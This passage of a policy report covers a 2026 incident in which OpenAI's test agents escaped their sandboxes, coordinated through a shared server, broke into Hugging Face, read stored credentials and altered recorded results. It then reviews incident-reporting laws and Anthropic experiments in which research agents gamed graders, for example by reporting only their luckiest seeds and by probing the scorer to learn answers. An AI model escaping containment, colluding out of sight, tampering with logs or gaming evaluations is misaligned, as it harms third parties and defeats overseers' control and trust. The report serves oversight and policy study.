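In its first public statement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. This was true of July 19, but the statement omitted the earlier warnings from May and June, which became public only in August. A week after that statement, OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. This was also true, but incomplete. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that an internal model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, had used material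 left by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to the server on July 19.

### METR's investigation

METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research to OpenAI. They spent six days there between July 29 and August 16 and studied about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board.

Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents handed out assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. A few declined, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" in written reasoning that OpenAI published.

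METR's investigation was independent, but OpenAI set its scope. OpenAI limited it to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the sightings in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behavior in training and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, although METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redaction removed information important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

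Most of the transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. The main counts are therefore probably about right, but the more detailed account of the agents' goals is less certain.

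METR used about $400,000 worth of computing in the exercise, or some $300 per transcript, which gives a rough price for outside checking. At that rate, analyzing 500 sessions a quarter, instead of only confirming that records of them exist, would cost an assessor about $150,000. Most research sessions are presumably shorter than the ones METR analyzed, which would lower the cost.

### Clauses drawn from the failures

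A clause limited to agents that can start training jobs would not have covered this incident. OpenAI had not given the ExploitGym agents permission to start them, and a list of the agents' permissions would not have shown the access they later took. The clause also has to cover agents in training and under test.

Drafters should also require companies to report monitoring coverage separately for each kind of work. Before July, OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but those monitors did not run on the ExploitGym evaluations. These facts are established, and they show that a company could report high average coverage while having none where it had switched off its other safeguards.

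The next failure was one of separation. The agents worked in separate sandboxes but shared a server on which they could leave messages, and that server could reach the internet. A clause might read:

> Agents that the company intends to keep apart must not share any service where they can leave data for one another. No test environment may have a route to the internet, directly or through another service.

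An assessor could check this by placing two harmless test agents in separate environments and trying to pass a message between them. The failure is well established, but the claim that the clause would have prevented the attack is an inference, because OpenAI had tested this sandbox and the agents got out through unknown flaws. With fewer shared services, an agent has fewer such flaws to find.

The incident supports only part of the argument for monitoring groups of agents. The Future of Life Institute had warned CAISI about agents whose individual steps all look acceptable, but many individual steps in this incident looked terrible. OpenAI later tested its automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before an agent takes them, on a sample of the transcripts. The reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one, so a monitor reading one agent at a time would probably have raised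 an alarm.

Watching the group would have helped more with judging the scale of the problem. On June 27, responders treated the alert as a matter of one evaluation run. What forced a proper investigation a week later was the agents' combined traffic, which brought down the server. That supports a modest requirement:

The company must monitor traffic on every service its agents share and be able to trace each message to the session it came from.

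METR did this kind of tracing afterwards for nearly all the messages it sampled, so it is feasible. It is less certain whether a company could do it quickly enough to matter.

A limit on detection delay has better support, and the incident provides some of the evidence needed to set one. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. At that average rate of 2.7 a minute, a ten-minute delay would allow about 27 actions and a one-hour delay about 160. The events of July 19 suggest a limit of less than three hours, because two hours and forty minutes after the alert, the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised it. The record doesn't show that a ten-minute limit is necessary, but a one-day limit would clearly be too long.

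OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be right, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior. The claim is therefore weak evidence that they would catch the next incident, which may look different. It also doesn't establish whether the alert would have come before July 9, when the agents broke into the system on Modal.

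A limit on delay would not have been enough in any case. On June 27 the alert did reach responders, who correctly traced it to agents using the server as a message board, and they let the run continue. The team that noticed the same behavior in May apparently did not get its observation to the people who needed it. OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. So an employee's observation should count as an alert, and the rule should settle in advance what happens when nobody is sure what an alert means:

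> If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they must pause the run. Only a named officer may restart it, after recording the cause in writing.

Established facts support the need for this clause. OpenAI restarted testing two days after finding that agents had taken over the server, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. On July 19, responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert. A named officer might have decided differently on July 7, but that is a guess. The 30-minute rule is easier to defend because it would have paused the runs about two hours before the agents read the secrets, if staff had treated the alert as serious.

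Stopping a model also requires knowing where it is running. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads from the research model's family by July 23, but it then found another checkpoint from the family and shut it down on July 29. A company should keep a current list of every running copy of its models.

METR's problems with the evidence support including a clause on record-keeping. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. Many transcripts were also missing small portions of an agent's work. METR found clear signs that agents had altered recorded results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR described the changes it found as small, obvious tests, but it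 could not rule out subtler changes.

> The company must record every action and its time where no agent can alter the records, and must preserve those records as soon as it opens an incident.

The gaps are established, but the danger that a future agent will rewrite its record well enough to mislead investigators is still an inference. It is a plausible one, because at least a fifth of the agents METR studied had expressed clear interest in tampering with their records.

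### Other incidents in 2026

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that Anthropic had disclosed cases similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. It also reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Google and Meta disclosed escapes too.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also had an incident during cybersecurity testing. METR cites AISI's report as another case of agents improvising message boards. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, AISI then worked with the code-hosting service GitHub to remove what the agents had left there, suspend an account and notify affected users. The firm warned that other organizations may have no comparable process.

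Both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases involved cheating, which suggests that hard or broken tests are a recurring trigger. The AISI case matters because a specification that bound only AI companies would leave out evaluators, such as CAISI, that run the same dangerous tests on the same models.

METR wants companies to log all such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. The log would be useful even without the investigations, since nobody can currently say whether escapes are becoming more common or companies are just reporting more of them.

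### Containment first or detection first

Policy institutes responded with different priorities. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, blamed both the AI companies' security practices and the regulatory structures that oversee them. Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of the commentary, also titled *Out of Bounds*, lists three remedies: enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting when a test breaches its boundaries, and stronger evaluation requirements.

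Verma (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection should come first, because companies cannot contain a loss of control they cannot detect. Companies moved quickly after the summer to lock down their systems, but in Verma's view their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

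The speed of the attack is a good reason to start with containment. Agents that can spread through another company's clusters in half a day leave little time for a person to read an alert, understand it and act. A network barrier also works without anyone having to recognize what an agent is doing. But the same events are also a reason for detection. OpenAI had barriers, and agents got past them in May and again in July, after the company had rebuilt the server and blocked the flaw it had found. People learned of each failure only because unusual activity was detected.

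Neither argument addresses what happened on June 27, when OpenAI detected the problem and decided it could wait. Better detection would have given the same staff another alert, which they would have judged the same way. A rule about who must stop a run, and when, deserves at least as much priority as containment or detection.

The balance between containment and monitoring also depends on the agent. A test of hacking ability can run in a sealed environment with no internet access, so containment should come first. A research agent cannot work without the company's code and computing cluster, so the company has to rely more on monitoring the agent and being able to stop it.

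*How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, called on the government to examine the systemic failures behind such incidents as a step toward meaningful regulation. Congress would be well placed to ask about everything that OpenAI put outside METR's scope, including why the warnings in May and June had no effect. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) took a firmer position at a joint event with CSIS, where Mackenzie Arnold, its managing director for US law and policy, said that voluntary reports from AI companies had proved insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and greater visibility into internal use.

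### What the companies changed

OpenAI's most concrete change is a requirement to monitor written reasoning in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models of Astra's class, the requirement covers every use with tools, which would include research agents.

It also adopted a version of the pause rule. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are "expected to pause the relevant activity". "Expected" is weaker than "must", and the rule applies only if someone has classified the alert as that severe. A separate target, to notify staff within 30 minutes, starts only when a monitor surfaces the activity, so it does not limit how long detection takes.

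OpenAI was still working on other measures when it announced them in August. It was building tools to halt a whole class of evaluations at once and to end a run automatically if nobody answered an alert, and it was drafting rules for escalating warnings and for deciding who may stop or restart a run. To contain agents, it removed the shared server from its research sandboxes, restricted internet access, and moved riskier work into more strongly isolated virtual machines. It also changed training to reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

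Anthropic's plan to place independent evaluators inside the company would address a weakness that OpenAI's measures do not. METR's team arrived at OpenAI ten days after the July 19 alert and worked from data that OpenAI selected or assembled at METR's request. Evaluators already inside OpenAI, with their own access to the records, could have started on the afternoon of the alert. They might also have asked in June why the run was still going.

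## Reporting duties for AI used inside companies

OpenAI decided how much to tell the public about the July incident and which parts of it METR could investigate. Fischer and Presta noted in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) at the end of November that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out. Some states and the European Union do require reports of serious incidents, and bills in Congress would go further. Most of these rules cover at least some AI that a company uses only internally, but it is less clear that they would produce the figures a monitoring specification needs.

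### The federal survey of 2024

The US government has compelled AI companies to report on unreleased models before. Early in 2024, the Commerce Department surveyed developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. That September, it proposed requiring companies to report every quarter on very large computing clusters and on training runs of more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). According to Insurance Journal (2024), companies would also have reported their cybersecurity measures and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

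The rule would have covered activity inside the companies, since they would have had to report a training run long before releasing the model. But it dealt mainly with the risk that outsiders might steal or misuse a model. A company could have answered every item on that list without mentioning what its own agents did on the cluster or who was watching them.

### State laws and the EU code

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first US law to require reports on internal use. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53. In the EU, companies can choose to follow the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

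| | Who it covers | What companies report | To whom, and how fast | Public? | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents; summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); incidents within 15 days, summaries every three months | No; anonymized yearly totals from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
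| RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; incidents within 72 hours, summaries every three months | No; anonymized yearly totals from 2028 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Serious incidents; a safety report on each covered model by the time it reaches the EU market | EU AI Office; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Mostly not; summaries where needed | In use since August 2025 |

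In both states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Otherwise an incident has to be severe before either law requires a report. Both define four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
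3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

California's legislators amended the rules to limit some categories of reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly. They also removed companies' risk assessments of internal use from the documents that companies must publish. The deception category is the only one likely to matter for research agents, because falsifying an experiment does not injure anyone.

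The quarterly summaries look more promising because they may be the only routine reports that cover a model used only inside the company. Neither California nor New York counts internal use as "deploying" a model, so it does not trigger the public transparency report. But neither law specifies what a company should measure, and a one-page summary concluding that the company's agents pose a low risk would probably satisfy both. California also lets the company choose a different schedule, while in New York the office has to agree to it.

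A precise rule could enter state law more easily through the "frontier AI framework" that large developers must publish. The framework has to describe how the company incorporates national standards and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must comply with what it publishes. If CAISI published a voluntary monitoring specification and a company wrote the specification's figures into its framework, those figures would bind that company. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This arrangement rewards vagueness, because a company that promises to monitor 99% of sessions breaks the law if it monitors 98%, while one that promises only "appropriate" monitoring runs little risk of a penalty.

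New York's new AI oversight office can tighten the state's rules by adding reporting requirements through regulation, including for information gathered after an incident (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office is still small. Its first full-time hire was reported in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state opened its registration portal on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

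The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the Act's duties mostly apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it is uncertain how far they cover a research model that the company uses only internally.

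### Bills and proposals in Washington

| | Who it covers | What companies report | To whom, and how fast | Public? | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; many duties apply only if, over three years, they have more than $50 million in revenue and spend at least $1 billion on AI development | Critical safety incidents, including any loss of control; summaries of risks from internal use | Commerce Department; incidents within 72 hours, summaries every three months | Reports no; audit findings yes, with redactions | House bill, introduced July 2026 |
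| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers and models that the Commerce Department designates | Evasion of oversight, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, ability to automate AI research, near-misses | Commerce Department; within 7 days | No | House bill, introduced June 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | People who work on AI | Nothing compulsory; protects those who report dangers, security flaws or violations of law | Regulators, Congress or a supervisor; no deadline | No duty to publish | Introduced May 2025, not enacted |
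| ARI's proposals | Frontier developers | Auditable measures of automated AI research and of human oversight | Federal government; quarterly, with material changes within four business days | No | Advocacy proposals, August and October 2026 |

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in committee. The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes its four kinds of incident from California, but stolen weights and loss of control count even if no one is killed or injured. This change matters greatly for research agents, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

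It would also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with their own frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a licensed verification organization as well. That organization would have access to the company's records, systems and staff, and would report at least every six months on whether the company's risk monitoring was adequate, including for AI used internally. Of the measures discussed, this one comes closest to providing an assessor for a monitoring specification.

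According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill would stop states from creating new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This emergency power only works if someone has told the government what the model is doing.

The FRONTIER Act's 10^26 computing threshold could also become a problem. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a definition can be so broad that it burdens fairly harmless models or so narrow that it misses dangerous ones. The Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. If better methods let companies train equally capable models with less computing, those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover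 them. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, must recommend each year whether to update that state's definitions.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also still a bill, leaves the thresholds to the Commerce Department. Its sponsor is Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and LegiScan's *US HB9477* (2026) shows no co-sponsors. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, his office said the country had lacked a clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an AI system.

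Moran's bill is unusual in making the automation of AI research reportable in itself. A company would have to report evidence that a model "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research or development, if the company reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Three parts of this trigger would cause trouble:

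- "Unprompted" could exclude nearly all research agents, because people assign them their work. If it only means that nobody asked the model to show off this ability, the trigger is much broader, and the bill does not settle which reading is right.
- "Materially" has no number attached, and METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic vary too widely to supply one.
- The company judges whether the implications are serious, and it has reasons to think they are not.

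The reporting trigger also depends on what a model can do, so a company could report that its agents now automate a large part of its research without saying how many of their sessions anyone monitors.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report what their company has not. SB 53 already does some of this. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees in California can now go to the authorities if they believe a developer has failed to report a critical safety incident or is not following its framework. But the legislature removed contractors from these protections, so an outside evaluator working inside a company might not have them. And employees can only report a company's failure to report an incident if the law required the company to report it.

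Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed the measure that best fits research agents. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), its August blueprint, would require companies to give the government confidential quarterly figures on the automation of their research and the state of human oversight. The figures would have to be auditable, and companies would have to report material changes within four business days, the deadline US securities law generally sets for public companies to report major events. In October, ARI proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, described a Senate disclosure bill that the Federal Trade Commission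 would enforce.

### What IFP would leave voluntary

The Institute for Progress sorts the information that would help outsiders understand automated AI research into five categories:

1. general AI capabilities and the science of AI, such as how performance improves with more computing;
2. capabilities that matter for AI research, such as coding, designing experiments and managing projects;
3. each company's automation of its own research, including how it divides its computing and how often people review or intervene in agents' work;
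4. each company's management of the risks, and any incidents;
5. "model behavior specifications", the documents that describe the values and norms a company trains its models to follow.

IFP wants companies to publish much of this voluntarily. It would legally require disclosure only of risk management, incidents and behavior specifications, and would also require protection for whistleblowers. IFP presents voluntary publication as a return to earlier practice. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture and training in detail in 2020, and Google published its scaling results in 2022. IFP thinks the leading American and Chinese companies already understand most of the general science, so publishing it would not change who is ahead. Facts about a particular company's automation are more sensitive, but IFP thinks the public interest in them outweighs that concern. It makes an exception for some cutting-edge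 breakthroughs.

If the legal duty covered only risk management, Congress would not have to decide which scientific results a company should publish, and a law about incidents would stay useful even if the automation of research stalled. However, IFP would leave the third category voluntary, and that category includes how often people review agents' work, broken down by type of task. These rates are among the most useful facts on the list for a monitoring specification, and a company with little human review is the least likely to volunteer them. It would make more sense to treat review rates as part of risk management and require companies to report them, at least in confidence.

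### Secrecy and the need to know

Companies have different reasons for keeping different facts secret. Competitors would learn about a company's priorities from how it divides its computing. Details of its monitoring would help attackers, as with the answers to CAISI, and might also help the agents. OpenAI's agents planned around a scorer they had read about, and a future model could learn from a published table that its developer does not monitor a certain kind of evaluation.

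These are good reasons to keep detailed figures from the public but not from the government. California and New York both take this approach. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center runs a confidential portal for incident reports and risk summaries, and SB 53 allows only staff with a specific need to know to see the summaries. New York's exemption from the freedom-of-information law appears to cite the wrong section of the act for the summaries, which could give someone grounds to request them.

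This secrecy means outsiders learn very little. Only a handful of companies meet the thresholds, so anonymized yearly totals might cover just a few incidents. Readers could not compare these totals with what the companies had said in public. Each company could instead publish its total monitoring coverage and give the breakdown by type of work only to the government and an auditor. This would reveal little to an attacker and let the public see whether coverage was falling.

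Confidential reports are also of little use to CAISI if they stay in a state office. SB 53 expressly allows California to share incident reports with the federal government, but does not expressly allow the same for the summaries on internal use. New York is allowed to share both. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

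The federal FRONTIER Act is inconsistent about whether the Commerce Department receives the unredacted annual audit. One provision gives the department only the redacted version, but another requires companies to send it an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publication. A company with something to hide would rely on the first provision, so the drafters should fix the inconsistency before the bill goes further.

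### The July incident as a test

IFP says that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident. The incident clearly falls outside three of the four reportable categories, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category, deception, is a closer call than IFP suggests. The exception for tests might not apply, because the agents were in a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. Some of them altered recorded results, and they later read credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. But OpenAI could have argued that this did not demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and no court has interpreted the phrase. Fischer and Presta more cautiously say that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' reporting threshold, which seems right.

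Even if the incident had qualified, the reporting deadlines would have made little difference. Counting from the alert of July 19, OpenAI would have had until August 3 to tell California and, if New York's law had been in force, until July 22 to tell New York. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, before both dates.

A broader reporting trigger would have mattered more for the earlier warnings. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it has lost control of a model. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to test agents that had taken over an internal server. If that counted as loss of control, a report would have been due on June 30, eleven days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. OpenAI might have argued that a compromised server in a test was an ordinary security problem, which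 is how its staff treated it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would have made that argument harder for OpenAI to make. It requires companies to report attempts to circumvent safeguards or obtain unauthorized access, even unsuccessful ones. It exempts behavior that occurs solely because a test was designed to elicit it, but the first warnings, in May, came from ordinary training runs. If the Commerce Department had designated the models, OpenAI would have had to report the behavior within seven days of knowing about it. A court might still have to decide whether a company "knows" about something that one team has seen but its leaders have not.

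Moran's bill also covers near-misses in which only luck or a third party's actions prevented harm. Hugging Face's detection of the intrusion fits that description fairly well, but the company would also have to show or concede that the harm it prevented posed a serious risk to national security or public safety.

The other measures would have done less. The rule proposed in 2024 would have covered the agents' hacking scores, as red-team results, but not necessarily their escape. The whistleblower bill might have protected an employee who raised the May warnings outside the company, but it would not have required anyone to raise them. ARI's quarterly figures could have revealed the lack of monitoring on these tests, but only if companies had to report on evaluations as well as research.

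In Europe, OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta found it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The attack arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents, but its guidance is not binding.

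### What to report first, and what can wait

Later incidents suggest that companies report late when reporting is left up to them. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after learning that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal before telling the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to acknowledge that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

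OpenAI later apologized to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A government or a victim can act on a partial account, for example by canceling stolen credentials. Early accounts are often wrong, which is a reason to wait, but the company can correct them later. The state laws allow developers to amend a report but do not require it. Moran's bill would require supplements as important facts emerge, which is better suited to incidents like July's, where OpenAI's first statement was accurate but left out the earlier warnings.

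Neither the state laws nor Moran's bill requires a company to tell the victim. An early report to a government office does little to help the company under attack unless the office passes it on.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, presents the law as a way to gather evidence before governments commit to stricter rules. It concludes that California will have to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents, and will need a response to the full automation of AI research. The law's narrow definition of an incident makes it harder to get enough information. If no breakout in a year as eventful as 2026 clearly qualified, the state could collect almost no evidence about the events it most needs to understand.

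### Reported facts that could set a threshold

Some of the facts in these laws and proposals could become limits in a specification, most obviously detection delay. An incident report under SB 53 must give the date of the incident but need not give the date of discovery. If a company files 20 days after an incident, it may have discovered the incident anywhere from 5 to 20 days after it happened. New York's shorter deadline would narrow that range to between 17 and 20 days, and Moran's bill would require the discovery date itself, or an approximate period. None of this is precise enough to support a limit measured in minutes. A useful report would give the times when the agent acted, when a monitor raised an alert, when someone able to stop the agent saw the alert, and when the agent stopped.

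Incident counts could also support a threshold, but only alongside a measure of how much work the agents did. Three escapes in 10,000 sessions would be alarming, but three in ten million might not be. The state laws require companies to report incidents but not the number of sessions, which ARI's quarterly figures could supply.

Two items in IFP's third category would work as triggers for stricter duties: the share of agents' tasks that a person reviews, and the share of experimental computing used for AI-designed experiments. A specification might require an outside assessor to examine whole experiments once AI-designed experiments used more than half of experimental computing. An auditor could check the computing total against the cluster's records, but CAISI would first have to decide who counts as having designed an experiment when a researcher picked the question and an agent planned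 the test.

Other reported facts may be useful background but would make poor thresholds. A company that rates the risk from internal use as "low" is applying its own standard, so two companies with the same monitoring could reach different ratings. The speed-up of AI research is too uncertain. METR's estimates for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the former pace, so if the limit were twice the former pace, nobody could be sure whether the company had crossed it. Behavior specifications describe how a model should act, and an assessor could compare them with transcripts, but they contain no quantity to limit.

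To encourage candor, Moran's bill would bar governments from regulating a company using the information it reports, except to respond to a risk or enforce the reporting duty. CAISI could probably still use the reports for voluntary guidance. A regulator that wanted to make the limits in that guidance binding might have to get its figures elsewhere, such as from the auditors that the FRONTIER Act would require.

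## Experiments with AI agents as researchers

An incident report starts from an event, such as a break-in or an overloaded server. An agent that produces a false research result may cause no such event. It might claim, for example, that a new training method makes a model less deceptive, and that claim can be false even if the company permitted every action the agent took to produce it.

In the simplest case, an agent reports only its luckiest run. Training runs with the same method and data get slightly different scores because each starts from different random numbers, set by a "seed". Suppose a method doesn't improve scores at all, and scores have a standard deviation of one point. An agent that makes 20 runs and reports only the best will show a gain of nearly two points on average. A monitor reading the agent's commands would see 20 ordinary training jobs and an accurate report of one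 of them.

A model is reward hacking when it gets a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading, but agents can also produce false results without cheating. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) set aside sabotage and worry about systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. They expect such errors because alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. The errors would leave a company wrongly confident that it had aligned a model.

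Most of the experiments so far use tasks that a computer can score, which should make oversight easier. Agents cheated on them anyway.

### Nine agents against two researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which nine agents worked for five days on one research problem. The agents had to work out how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat replies was better.

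The score was the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score when trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% right and the student could reach 80% with correct answers to learn from, a method that brings the student to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The comparison favored the agents, because the two researchers would have worked only about 110 hours combined at eight hours a day, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents were free to invent their own.

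Wen and colleagues had removed the correct answers from the agents' sandboxes. To get a score, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server. The agents found several ways around this:

- On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignore the teacher.
- On coding problems, where the student had to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs and read off the result. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model, and which of those groups tended to be correct.
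- Agents trained with many seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- Agents changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. They did this for the five predictions they were least sure of.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the environment. In its summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Neither account states how many there were or explains how the team detected them.

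The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this. They found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways.

The agents' methods scored below 0.97 on new data. The best one scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on math and made coding performance worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method used in that trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The trial is therefore weak evidence about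 whether the best method would work on a large model.

### Ten alignment failures

The follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had much better defenses. Its agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small open models out of ten bad behaviors, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours, and each method they tried got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

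Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, as a percentage. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero instead of the 53% an ordinary average would give. They also threw out any method that significantly damaged the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

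Agents submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions. The operating system blocked their access to another benchmark, which their instructions never mentioned. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the software locked the text so the agent could not change it to fit the result. One AI monitor checked the code for banned data, and another checked that the code matched the paper. Any later edit to the code required new approval.

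For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. That is a fairly low bar, but the methods the team chose to test further also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an open-source tool that simulates adversarial conversations.

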